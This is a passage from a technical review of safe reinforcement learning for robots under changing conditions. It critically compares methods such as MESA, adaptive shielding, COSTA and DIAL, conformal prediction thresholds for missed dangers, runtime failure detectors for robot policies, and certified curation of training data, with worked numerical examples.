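Luo and colleagues tested MESA in five simulated domains, with five runs in each. In two navigation tasks, they changed how the agent's controls affected its movement. In a third, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the length of the pole changed. In the other two, a Cheetah or Ant robot had to run without power in one of its joints. The agent's observations didn't directly show any of these changes.

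| Task | Training environments | Steps from each | Steps from the new environment | Violations among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole on a cart | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cheetah, disabled joint | 4 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant, disabled joint | 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

MESA reduced violations during online learning by up to half, with similar task performance. The most informative baseline is a critic trained on pooled data and then on the same adaptation set. In navigation, MESA had only slightly fewer violations than this critic. Luo and colleagues suggest that the changes in dynamics barely affected which behaviour was safe, so one critic could work for all the environments. MESA's advantage was much larger when joints were disabled. A movement that is safe when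 one joint is disabled may topple the robot when a different joint is disabled, so a single critic represents the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour poorly.

But the pooled critic also had a lower learning rate than MESA's critic during adaptation and online learning (0.0003 versus 0.001). Both took the same number of adaptation steps, so part of MESA's advantage could come from its larger steps. A test with equal learning rates would have settled this.

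Luo and colleagues also tested the Cheetah with some joints at 50 to 95% of their power, after training only on complete failures. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. They take this as evidence that MESA can adapt to dynamics outside its training environments. However, a weakened joint lies between a healthy one and a failed one, and the training data contained both. The pole task tests extrapolation more clearly because the training poles were between 0.4 and 0.8 long and the new one was 1.0. MESA did about as well as the other methods there.

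### The price of the adaptation data

MESA needs examples of violations from the new environment before the agent starts its task there. Luo and colleagues collected the adaptation data with a random policy, and in the Ant task more than a quarter of the steps were violations. They didn't end these episodes at the first violation, so a single fall may have been counted many times. This way of collecting data works in a simulator, but not on a real robot that breaks when it falls.

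The reported reduction in violations covers only the online phase and leaves out the violations in the adaptation set. This doesn't affect the comparison with the pooled critic, because that critic used the same set. But a developer deciding whether to collect such a set should add those violations to the total.

Less adaptation data may be enough. On the Cheetah task, a quarter of the data (10,000 steps, or ten episodes) worked nearly as well as the full set. Performance declined with an eighth, because the critic had too little data to learn what was dangerous in the new environment. At the full set's violation rate, a quarter of the data would still contain about 600 unsafe steps.

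Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier deployments, which can supply the training environments. But a new environment has no accident logs yet, so a developer would have to stage the violations there, for example with a tethered robot.

MESA also assumes that the definition of a violation stays the same, whereas it changes in the earlier example of the robot that starts to carry glassware. Luo and colleagues relax this assumption in a maze illustration, where they change which positions are unsafe by moving the gaps in the walls. MESA's risk map adapted to the new gaps in fewer training steps than the pooled critic's. This suggests that MESA could handle some changes in what is unsafe if the adaptation data carry the new labels, but the illustration shows only risk maps and does not measure how many collisions an agent would have.

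### Caution where models disagree

CARL (Cautious Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning), which Jesse Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, learns to predict what an action will do instead of learning its long-term risk directly. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the agent first trains in several source environments and learns a set of dynamics models and a function that recognises unsafe states. In a new environment, it uses the models to plan and is cautious where their predictions are uncertain.

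If some models predict that a stride will keep the robot on the ledge and others predict a fall, the robot avoids the stride. It can do this without first falling in the new environment, which is an advantage over MESA. But disagreement is only a rough measure of error. If all the models were trained on ledges with good grip, they may all predict that the stride is safe on ice.

In Luo and colleagues' tests, CARL and a version of it limited to recorded data did best on the first navigation task but made little progress on the second. In the tests with disabled joints, they mostly avoided violations, but only because they hardly learned to run. Luo and colleagues blame the planning algorithm, so the results give little evidence about whether caution based on disagreement would work with a better planner.

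### Inferring the dynamics without retraining

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* presents a method that adapts a dynamics model by solving a small equation instead of retraining a network. Its model, a *function encoder*, predicts the next state as a weighted sum of $k$ learned functions:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

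Before deployment, the method trains the functions $g_i$ on a million recorded steps under varied dynamics, then keeps them fixed. In a new environment, it finds the weights $b_i$ that best fit the steps observed so far. It also gives these weights to the policy as a description of the current dynamics.

Suppose one function predicts the robot's movement on a dry ledge and another predicts the extra slide on a wet one. Over three steps, the second function predicts slides of 4, 6 and 8 cm, but the robot slides only 2, 3 and 4 cm. The best weight for the second function is therefore 0.5, so this ledge is half as slippery as the wet one. The main advantage over MESA is that the robot learns this without falling, whereas MESA's critic needs examples of violations.

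However, the method has to know how to recognise danger in a predicted state. In most of the experiments, this meant keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. The shield then works as follows:

1. If the robot is far enough from danger, it acts without a check.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the model predicts the next state after each.
3. The shield computes how far each predicted state is from a violation and subtracts a margin for error.
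4. The robot takes one of the highest-scoring actions that pass, or the highest-scoring action overall if none does.

The margin depends on recent prediction errors. The shield subtracts twice the error bound from the predicted distance, once for the robot's position and once for the obstacle's. If a predicted state is 8 cm beyond the minimum distance and the bound is 3 cm, 2 cm remain, so the shield allows the action.

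The method's guarantee limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its bound and $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes. The experiments set $\delta$ to 0.02. If no action passes at one step in ten, the guarantee allows almost 12% of steps to be unsafe. Nothing in the theorem keeps $\bar\epsilon$ small.

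It also assumes that the error bound holds with probability $1-\delta$, that the robot can sense the relevant obstacles, that its distance from danger changes smoothly with its state, and that the hidden parameters stay constant during an episode. During the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors to set its margin but doesn't yet apply the margin. These steps make no difference to a long-run average, but they may be the most dangerous part of the episode for a robot whose first violation is a fall.

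Even if a safe action is always available, a 2% limit isn't strict by the standard of these experiments. RCPO, a comparison algorithm that penalises violations in the reward, took unsafe steps 0.6% to 2.5% of the time during training, and stayed below 2% in five of eight tasks. The full method added the shield to RCPO, along with a training term that discourages actions with high predicted cost. Its violation rate was lower than RCPO's in seven tasks when the shield evaluated 50 actions, but in only two when it evaluated 20. The paper attributes the lack of a pattern to random sampling and prediction errors. With three runs per setting, chance could also explain much of it.

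To test beyond the training range, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors of 0.15–0.3 or 1.7–2.5; training had used 0.3–1.7. They also added obstacles in three of the four types of task. The full method combined high reward with few violations in all four types. Some comparison algorithms were also safe but earned less reward, and others varied widely. These results are better evidence of extrapolation than MESA's results with weakened joints, although the new factors lie just beyond the training range and all the tests were simulations.

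The result is more impressive because the comparison algorithms received the true hidden parameters as inputs. But knowing the parameters isn't enough to make an algorithm safe. In a separate comparison of six algorithms, varying the dynamics during training raised the total cost in one set of tasks from 18.0 to 38.4, even though the algorithms received the new parameter values.

Kwon and colleagues' shield for diabetes treatment uses a similar weighted model.

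### When the safety rule changes

MESA keeps the safety rule fixed and changes the dynamics. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduces COSTA, which assumes the same dynamics everywhere but a safety rule that varies, so it must infer which states are unsafe. Guan, Xue and colleagues call their work the first formal treatment of offline safe meta-reinforcement learning, although the MESA paper had already posed a version of the problem in 2021.

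COSTA uses an encoder, a network that turns a short record of behaviour and its costs into a code for the current rule. The encoder may identify the demonstrator's habits instead of the rule. Suppose only falls count as violations in one building, while stumbles also count in another, so demonstrators walk more slowly in the second. The encoder can tell the recordings apart by speed alone. A robot that walks quickly in the stricter building would then get the code for the looser rule.

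Guan and colleagues prevent this by changing the cost labels. For each training task, they learn a model of which steps are unsafe. They then relabel a recording's movements using another task's model, and train the encoder to give the result a different code from the original recording's. They also label another task's movements using the original task's model, and train the encoder to give those a code similar to the original recording's.

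In deployment, the agent tries stored codes, usually up to ten per training task. It stops a trial when the total cost exceeds the limit by a set margin. It gets the final code from the best trials, preferring those that earned a high reward within the limit.

In six simulated environments, COSTA's average cost after this search was 0.45, where 1 is the limit. Four other methods that also had to identify the task averaged between 2.6 and 5.4. One of them, FOCAL, averaged 0.65 when it could use recorded data from the task, but 3.86 when it had to collect its own. Most of its violations therefore came from misidentifying the task rather than from a lack of safe behaviours.

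These tests seem to have used the same tasks for training and deployment, since one comparison method received the task's index and its recorded data. If so, they show that COSTA can recognise a familiar rule, which is easier than learning a new one. The agent must also be able to tolerate some violations during the trials. If a violation is a fall, the robot may fall each time it tries a wrong code.

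*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) infers constraints from what demonstrators avoid while pursuing a known reward, so nobody has to label unsafe steps. If every demonstration is of the same task, such a method may treat all the places nobody visited as unsafe. *DIAL* therefore uses demonstrations of several tasks, in which demonstrators had reasons to go to different places.

DIAL learns a distribution of safety scores for each trajectory instead of a single score. A *risk level* $\lambda$ then determines how much weight the worst outcomes get. At $\lambda = 1$, the method uses the average of the distribution, and at $\lambda = 0.5$, the average of its worst half. Suppose a walk is equally likely to score 0.9 or 0.5. Its estimated risk, which is one minus the score, is 0.3 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$. A risk limit of 0.4 would therefore allow the walk only at $\lambda = 1$.

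To adapt to a new task, the developer tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that works best. Yoo and Seo report better safety and higher success rates than the methods they compared it with, and say that adjusting $\lambda$ can correct for demonstrators who were too bold or too careful. But $\lambda$ only changes how cautious the agent is about the dangers in the learned distribution. If the demonstrators never had a reason to avoid stumbling, no value of $\lambda$ will make a robot carrying glassware avoid it. Trying out several values in the new environment may also cause accidents.

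### Conditions that training left out

Each method prepares the predictor for a certain kind of change. Suppose the new ledge has sudden gusts of wind, which none of the training environments had. None of the experiments tested such a case, but the way each method works suggests how it could fail.

| Method | What may change | Data from the new environment | Likely failure in gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
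| MESA | Dynamics | Steps that include violations | If no gust comes during adaptation, the critic misses the danger |
| CARL | Dynamics | Experience gathered cautiously | The models agree on a prediction without wind, or disagree so much that the robot hardly moves |
| Adaptive shielding | Dynamics that the learned functions can describe | Steps from the current episode, which can all be safe | The first gust comes before the error margin has grown |
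| COSTA | Safety rule | Trial runs with cost labels | The encoder mistakes the effects of wind for a different rule |
| DIAL | Task and suitable level of caution | Trials at several risk levels | The robot becomes more cautious everywhere, including sheltered places |

MESA and adaptive shielding would adapt more easily to a steady wind than to rare gusts, because even a short recording would show the steady wind's effects. A small adaptation set may contain no gusts, so even a predictor trained to adapt from little data may not learn their effects.

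## Detecting and limiting the predictor's errors in deployment

Even with varied training environments, a robot can meet gusts of wind that none of them contained. Developers therefore need to measure how often the predictor is wrong, detect when its estimates are unreliable, and choose a threshold that keeps missed dangers below a known rate.

### Good ranking with a bad threshold

The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous cases that the predictor labels safe, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that it labels dangerous. Both rates depend on the threshold.

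Two other measures don't involve a threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random dangerous case gets a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted risk and observed frequency. To estimate it, a developer groups similar predictions, finds the gap between each group's average prediction and its accident rate, and averages the gaps.

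Suppose a robot makes half of its ten-step walks on dry ledges and half on wet ones. A walk counts as dangerous if it ends in a fall. The table compares three predictors at a threshold of 0.2.

| Predicted risk (dry, wet) | AUROC | Calibration error | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18, 0.65 | 0.74 | 0 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.018, 0.065 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.42, 0.42 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

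The predictions in the top row are exactly right, but the AUROC is only 0.74 because some dry walks end in a fall and some wet ones don't. Dividing every prediction by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but the threshold of 0.2 now misses every fall. A threshold of 0.05 would restore the original decisions. The constant prediction of 0.42 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the ledges at any threshold.

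### Disagreement and novelty

A developer can't measure these error rates in a new environment before accidents happen there. Disagreement among several predictors gives some warning without any accidents, and so do inputs that look unlike the training data.

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained several collision predictors, each on a different random resample of the data. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. The robot moved more slowly where the predictions were uncertain. Kahn and colleagues also used dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Dropout takes less computation than training many networks, but it underestimates the uncertainty.

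In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) had a robot check whether a camera image resembled its training images. If it did, the robot relied on its learned collision predictor, and otherwise it used a cautious hand-designed behaviour. The robot drove 50% faster than a safe baseline in familiar types of environment. In unfamiliar ones, the cautious behaviour let it collect new training data safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) combined dropout and resampling to recognise unfamiliar pedestrian behaviour, and the simulated agent avoided such pedestrians more cautiously.

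Suppose five networks predict risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40 for a walk along a ledge. The average is 0.18, below the threshold of 0.2. If the developer adds one standard deviation, about 0.12, the total is 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the robot stays off the ledge.

But networks that share a gap in their training data can all give the same wrong answer, as with CARL's models on ice. A novelty detector also fails if the robot can't sense wetness, because a wet ledge produces the same inputs as a dry one. Both signals respond to unfamiliar inputs, so they miss changes that affect only the consequences of an action.

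Novelty detection can also raise needless alarms. For example, a new floor colour may greatly change the camera image without making the floor more slippery.

### A threshold with a limit on missed dangers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, uses recorded outcomes to choose a threshold with a known error rate. It can limit missed dangers even if the predictor's scores are badly calibrated.

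The developer needs $n$ recorded failures that played no part in training, and the predictor's score for each. To keep the missed-danger rate at or below $\alpha$, they set

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

and flag every action whose score is at or above the $k$-th smallest failure score. The brackets mean rounding down. The argument for the limit is short:

1. The system misses a new failure only if its score is below the $k$-th smallest recorded score.
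2. The new failure is then among the $k$ lowest-scoring of all $n+1$ failures, counting itself.
3. If the new failure is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, the chance of this is at most $k/(n+1)$.
4. By the choice of $k$, that is at most $\alpha$.

With 49 failures and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 5. If the five lowest failure scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.31, the system flags every action with a score of 0.31 or more.

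The method requires $k$ to be at least 1, which means at least 9 failures for a limit of 10% and 99 for a limit of 1%. With only 9, the threshold is the lowest failure score, so one failure with an unusually low score can cause many false alarms.

The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over all the sets of failures the developer might have recorded, so the true rate for a particular set can be higher. With 49 independent failures and a limit of 10%, about one set in eight produces a threshold that misses more than 15% of new failures.

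Training failures are unsuitable for setting the warning threshold because a network that has memorised an accident gives it an unusually high score. The threshold would then be too high, and the system would miss more new failures. Ten steps before the same fall also count as only one failure, so a developer can use one score per episode, such as the highest score before the fall. This limits only how often the system gives no warning at all, and a warning may still come too late.

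This method would set a threshold ten times lower for the predictor whose estimates were ten times too low, so the decisions would be the same as before. It can't correct poor ranking, though. If the scores are random, a threshold that catches nine in ten failures also flags about nine in ten safe actions.

### When recorded failures are no longer typical

The third step of the argument requires the old failures and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are independent draws from the same distribution, but distribution shift can make it false. Suppose the system misses 10% of ordinary falls, but gusts now cause a fifth of all falls and the system misses all of those because the predictor gives them low scores. The missed-danger rate rises to $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 = 28\%$.

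Even if the miss rate stays the same, the number of missed dangers can grow. A system that misses a tenth of falls misses about two per 100 walks on the dry ledge, but between six and seven on the wet ledge, where falls are more common.

Policy learning also violates the assumption. As the agent learns to avoid actions that the predictor rates as risky, more of its remaining failures come from actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. If the system blocks every action with a score of 0.31 or more, all the failures that still happen score below 0.31. Recalibrating on these failures alone would lower the threshold each time, because the $k$-th smallest of their scores is always below the old threshold. Updating the predictor also changes the scores, so the developer has to recompute the threshold for every version.

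### Reweighting the old failures

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues extended conformal prediction in 2019 to cases where some situations become more common but each remains as dangerous as before. Every recorded failure gets a weight $w_i$ equal to the density ratio for its situation, and the new situation gets a weight $w_{\text{new}}$. Let $p_i$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ be these weights divided by the total of all $n+1$ weights. With the failures sorted from lowest to highest score, $k$ is now the largest number for which

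$$p_{\text{new}} + p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(k-1)} \le \alpha.$$

With equal weights, this gives the same $k$ as before.

Suppose 10 of the 49 recorded failures happened near the edge, and a faster robot now spends relatively more time there. Failures near the edge get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1, so the recorded weights add up to 79. A new situation near the edge raises the total to 83, and a limit of 10% allows 8.3. The new situation uses 4. If the lowest-scoring recorded failure was also near the edge, it uses another 4, leaving 0.3, which is too little for another failure. The threshold is therefore the second-lowest failure score, 0.15, instead of the fifth-lowest, 0.31.

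If the recordings contain nothing like the new situation, its density ratio is infinite and no recorded score can serve as a threshold, so the system has to flag the action. This is a sensible response to missing coverage, but in practice the developer has only estimates of the ratios and must therefore recognise when coverage is missing. The developer can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell recorded inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no accidents in the new environment.

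Reweighting doesn't help when the dynamics change. If the robot can't sense rain, the inputs look the same before and after the rain starts, so every weight stays at 1.

### Adjusting the threshold after each failure

Gibbs and Candès took another approach in 2021 with *adaptive conformal inference*, which corrects the threshold whenever it turns out to have been wrong. Applied to missed dangers, it works with a changing target $\alpha_t$, which replaces $\alpha$ in the formula for $k$. After the $t$-th failure,

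$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the system missed the failure and 0 if it flagged it, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each miss lowers the target by 0.045, which makes the system more cautious. Each failure that the system flags raises the target by 0.005.

The method limits the long-run missed-danger rate without assuming exchangeability. Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

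$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

The target can't fall below $-\eta$. Once it is zero or less, the system flags everything, so it can't miss a failure and the target rises again. The average missed-danger rate over $T$ failures therefore exceeds $\alpha$ by at most $(\alpha_1+\eta)/(\eta T)$. In the example, this limit is $3/T$ if the target starts at 0.1, so the average is at most 25% after 20 failures and 11% after 300.

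A robot that breaks when it falls may never reach 300 failures. The average miss rate can also stay within the limit despite a run of misses just after rain, if a long period of excessive caution offsets them. A system that ignored the predictor, flagging everything nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, would meet a 10% limit. The guarantee doesn't limit misses on wet ledges specifically, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

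The updates also require knowing what would have happened after blocked actions, which the system can't observe. If it blocks every flagged action, the only failures it observes are misses, so the target can only go down. With the 49 recorded failures above, two misses lower the target from 0.1 to 0.01. At that point $k$ is 0 and the system blocks every action, so no more failures happen and the target never rises again.

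If a developer counted every blocked action as a correctly flagged failure, nine blocks would offset one miss even if all nine actions were harmless, and the system would become less cautious. The rule works as intended only if the alarm doesn't change what the robot does, for instance in a supervised trial where the robot continues after a warning and a person records the outcome.

### Detectors trained on successful runs

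Much of the work on failure detection in 2025 and 2026 concerns robots that learn tasks by imitating demonstrations. This work usually defines failure as not completing the task, for example because the robot dropped an object. Such failures aren't necessarily safety accidents, and a detector that recognises them may miss dangerous movements when the robot completes its task.

Most of these detectors calibrate their thresholds on successful runs, so the conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The threshold usually changes over the run because normal scores do. At each moment, it equals the average score of the successful calibration runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

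Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, used only successful runs for training and calibration, because failures are too varied to collect in full. Their system, FAIL-Detect, scores how unusual the robot's observations or planned actions are. They tried several scoring methods. The most reliable one trained a network to turn familiar observations into something close to standard random noise, then measured how far a new observation landed from the centre of that noise.

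In four simulated tasks, the camera was moved up by 10 cm partway through some runs. A real two-armed robot was tested with crumpled or unfamiliar towels. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages somewhat overstate performance because they use whichever scoring method did best in each condition.

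In the simulations, a threshold set using successes from ordinary conditions still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, such a threshold sometimes flagged nearly every successful run with a changed towel, because these runs were slower and jerkier and so looked unusual. Calibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but a developer has to collect those first. For future work, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adjusting the significance level $\alpha$ during a run. If the robot stopped at every alarm, though, no one would know whether the stopped runs would have succeeded.

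Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, present a detector called FIPER. To reduce needless alarms, it raises one only when recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy is also undecided about what to do. FIPER measures indecision by sampling many possible action sequences and scoring how widely they spread. A policy that chooses clearly between passing an obstacle on the left or the right gets a much lower score than one whose samples are scattered everywhere.

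They tested it on three simulated and two real tasks. The table gives averages over all five tasks for conformal limits on false alarms from 1% to 10%.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores are high | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores are high | One constant | 59% | 13% |
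| Either score is high | One constant | 93% | 57% |

Römer and colleagues highlight the top row, which had the best balance of accuracy and early warning, but their guarantee doesn't cover that threshold. It uses a separate quantile for each moment, which limits false alarms at that moment, but a long run has many moments when one could occur. With the two thresholds the guarantee covers, the detector missed 28% and 41% of failures. The researchers also chose the threshold type and time-window length by performance across these same five environments, so results on a new task could be worse.

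Even the two thresholds covered by the proof produced more false alarms than intended, partly because many of the test runs contained changes that the calibration runs didn't. On the real robots, each detector also had only ten successful runs for calibration, which is too few. Even a threshold set at the highest of ten scores has up to a one-in-eleven chance of a false alarm on a new success, so ten runs can't guarantee a limit of 1%, or even 9%. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs for training and calibration, and acknowledge that the proof requires separate sets.

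*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) presents FIDeL, a system that flags unusual observations with a conformal threshold, then uses a vision-language model to check whether each one threatens the task. This can remove false alarms about harmless changes in the scene. But the vision-language model can also misclassify a real failure as harmless, and the conformal threshold doesn't limit how often that happens.

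### Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A robot that follows written instructions meets new tasks all the time, and a novelty detector may flag every one of them. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, therefore trained a failure detector on both successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested it on others. The robots used *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. SAFE reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether the run will fail. (It is unrelated to SAFER.)

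The real-robot data covered 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a marker in a cup, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. In each of five repetitions, Gu and colleagues set aside three randomly chosen tasks for testing. The table compares the AUROC of SAFE's simpler version with that of two novelty detectors, which they adapted to learn from failures as well as successes.

| Detector | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
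|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

SAFE's AUROC fell only slightly on new tasks in simulation but much more on the real robot, where it was 0.64. This means that SAFE gave the failed run the higher score in only 64% of random pairs of one failed and one successful run. The novelty detectors did no better than chance on new real-robot tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that failures on the real robot were more varied and so had less in common across tasks.

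They calibrated the threshold on successes from the seen tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the chosen limit in two of five sets of tests and above it in the other three. They attribute the excess to a difference between the calibration and test scores. Such a failure of exchangeability is expected when the tasks are new.

For one model in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved, so it had probably detected a difficult task or starting position rather than a mistake in progress. Such early warnings are useful for deciding whether to start, but less useful for choosing when to intervene. Simulated successes also stop early while failures run until time is up, so a detector could score well just by counting steps. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their AUROC tests by comparing runs of the same task at the same length.

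Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to make SAFE more reliable by preparing it for likely changes. They reran the robot with added objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions, and used these runs for both training and calibration. In real-robot tests with new objects, tasks and lighting, this improved on SAFE for both models they tried.

On the real robot, SAFECAST improved on SAFE's F1 score, which combines the share of failures flagged with the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over nine threshold settings, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one model, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. For the other model, it rose from 0.75 to 0.81, against 0.77 for always predicting failure. A constant alarm scores well on F1 when failures are common, so its scores here don't mean it would be useful. The comparisons do show that the detectors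 missed many failures at the thresholds tested.

Rajaprakash and colleagues' AUROC figures aren't comparable with those for SAFE above, because they used a limited set of thresholds, and in their table always predicting failure scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5. Adding altered runs to the calibration set restores the conformal guarantee only if the alterations resemble what the robot will meet and occur in the right proportions. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the original and altered runs are exchangeable.

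*FailureSpot* (2026) estimates when a failure begins, not just whether the run will fail. It also sets its threshold from successful runs on seen tasks and applies that threshold to new tasks, so its guarantee doesn't cover the new tasks either.

### Certifying the recordings

A guarantee about existing recordings doesn't depend on what happens in deployment. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use this to limit the share of unsafe trajectories in the data from which a policy learns. A trajectory counts as unsafe if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. The method has four steps:

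1. A labeller compares pairs of short clips and says which is safer. A network learns a safety score for states from these comparisons.
2. The method scores each trajectory by the average over its states.
3. The labeller checks 200 randomly chosen trajectories and says whether each exceeded the budget.
4. The method uses these 200 answers to choose how many of the highest-scoring trajectories to keep, and a policy learns to imitate them.

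In the fourth step, the method first tests the top 15% of trajectories and then gradually larger selections. It stops at the first selection that fails and keeps the last one that passed. A selection passes if the probability of finding so few unsafe trajectories in it would be at most $\delta$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the selection were unsafe.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 trajectories and the labeller checked 200 of them, including 30 of the 150 in the top 15%. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the selection passes if at most 4 of the 30 are unsafe. If 38 of the 150 were unsafe, just over a quarter, a random sample of 30 would contain 4 or fewer unsafe trajectories only 7% of the time, which is below $\delta$. It would contain 5 or fewer 16% of the time, which is above $\delta$.

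The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that is more than a quarter unsafe. This holds for any scoring network, provided that the checked trajectories are a uniform random sample from the pool, their labels are correct, and the developer fixes the scores and candidate selections before drawing the sample. Haroon and Fleming took all labels from the simulators' cost functions, so they haven't tested the method with human labellers.

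The 10% limit on false certificates applies to the whole procedure, not to each certificate. If a pool leads to a certificate only 20% of the time, up to half of its certificates could be wrong. For the simulated Ant robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification with each certificate. Across their tests, the overall rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%.

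The method certified its selection on only 4 of 15 tasks and returned a cautious, uncertified selection on the other 11. The resulting policies stayed within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, so at least 8 of the 11 uncertified selections still produced a safe policy. However, a policy could be unsafe even when few of the selected trajectories were. On the Swimmer task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies that imitated only trajectories within the budget exceeded it on 3 of the 15 tasks.

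The certificate can still help other learning methods. CDT, a stronger algorithm, stayed within the budget in all 36 runs on the four certified tasks when trained on the method's selections. When trained on the full data, it had exceeded the budget by nearly half on the two navigation tasks among those four. With a looser limit of 40% unsafe trajectories, CDT exceeded the budget on every navigation task for at least one selection, because it seeks high rewards and unsafe trajectories often have them.

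For a risk predictor, the same kind of audit could estimate how many unsafe examples are in the unlabelled pool, a number that PU learning requires. The labeller would have to recognise near misses as well as accidents, and judge short sequences instead of whole trajectories.

A certificate covers only the recordings, so rain doesn't invalidate it, but it doesn't limit how often the robot falls on a wet ledge. Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies directly by running them and checking whether each episode exceeded its budget. Pooled over the 15 tasks, the estimated chance of exceeding the budget was 22%, compared with 63% for policies that imitated all the data. A direct test measures the policy's own behaviour, but the developer has to let the robot act, and possibly fall, in the conditions the result is meant to cover.
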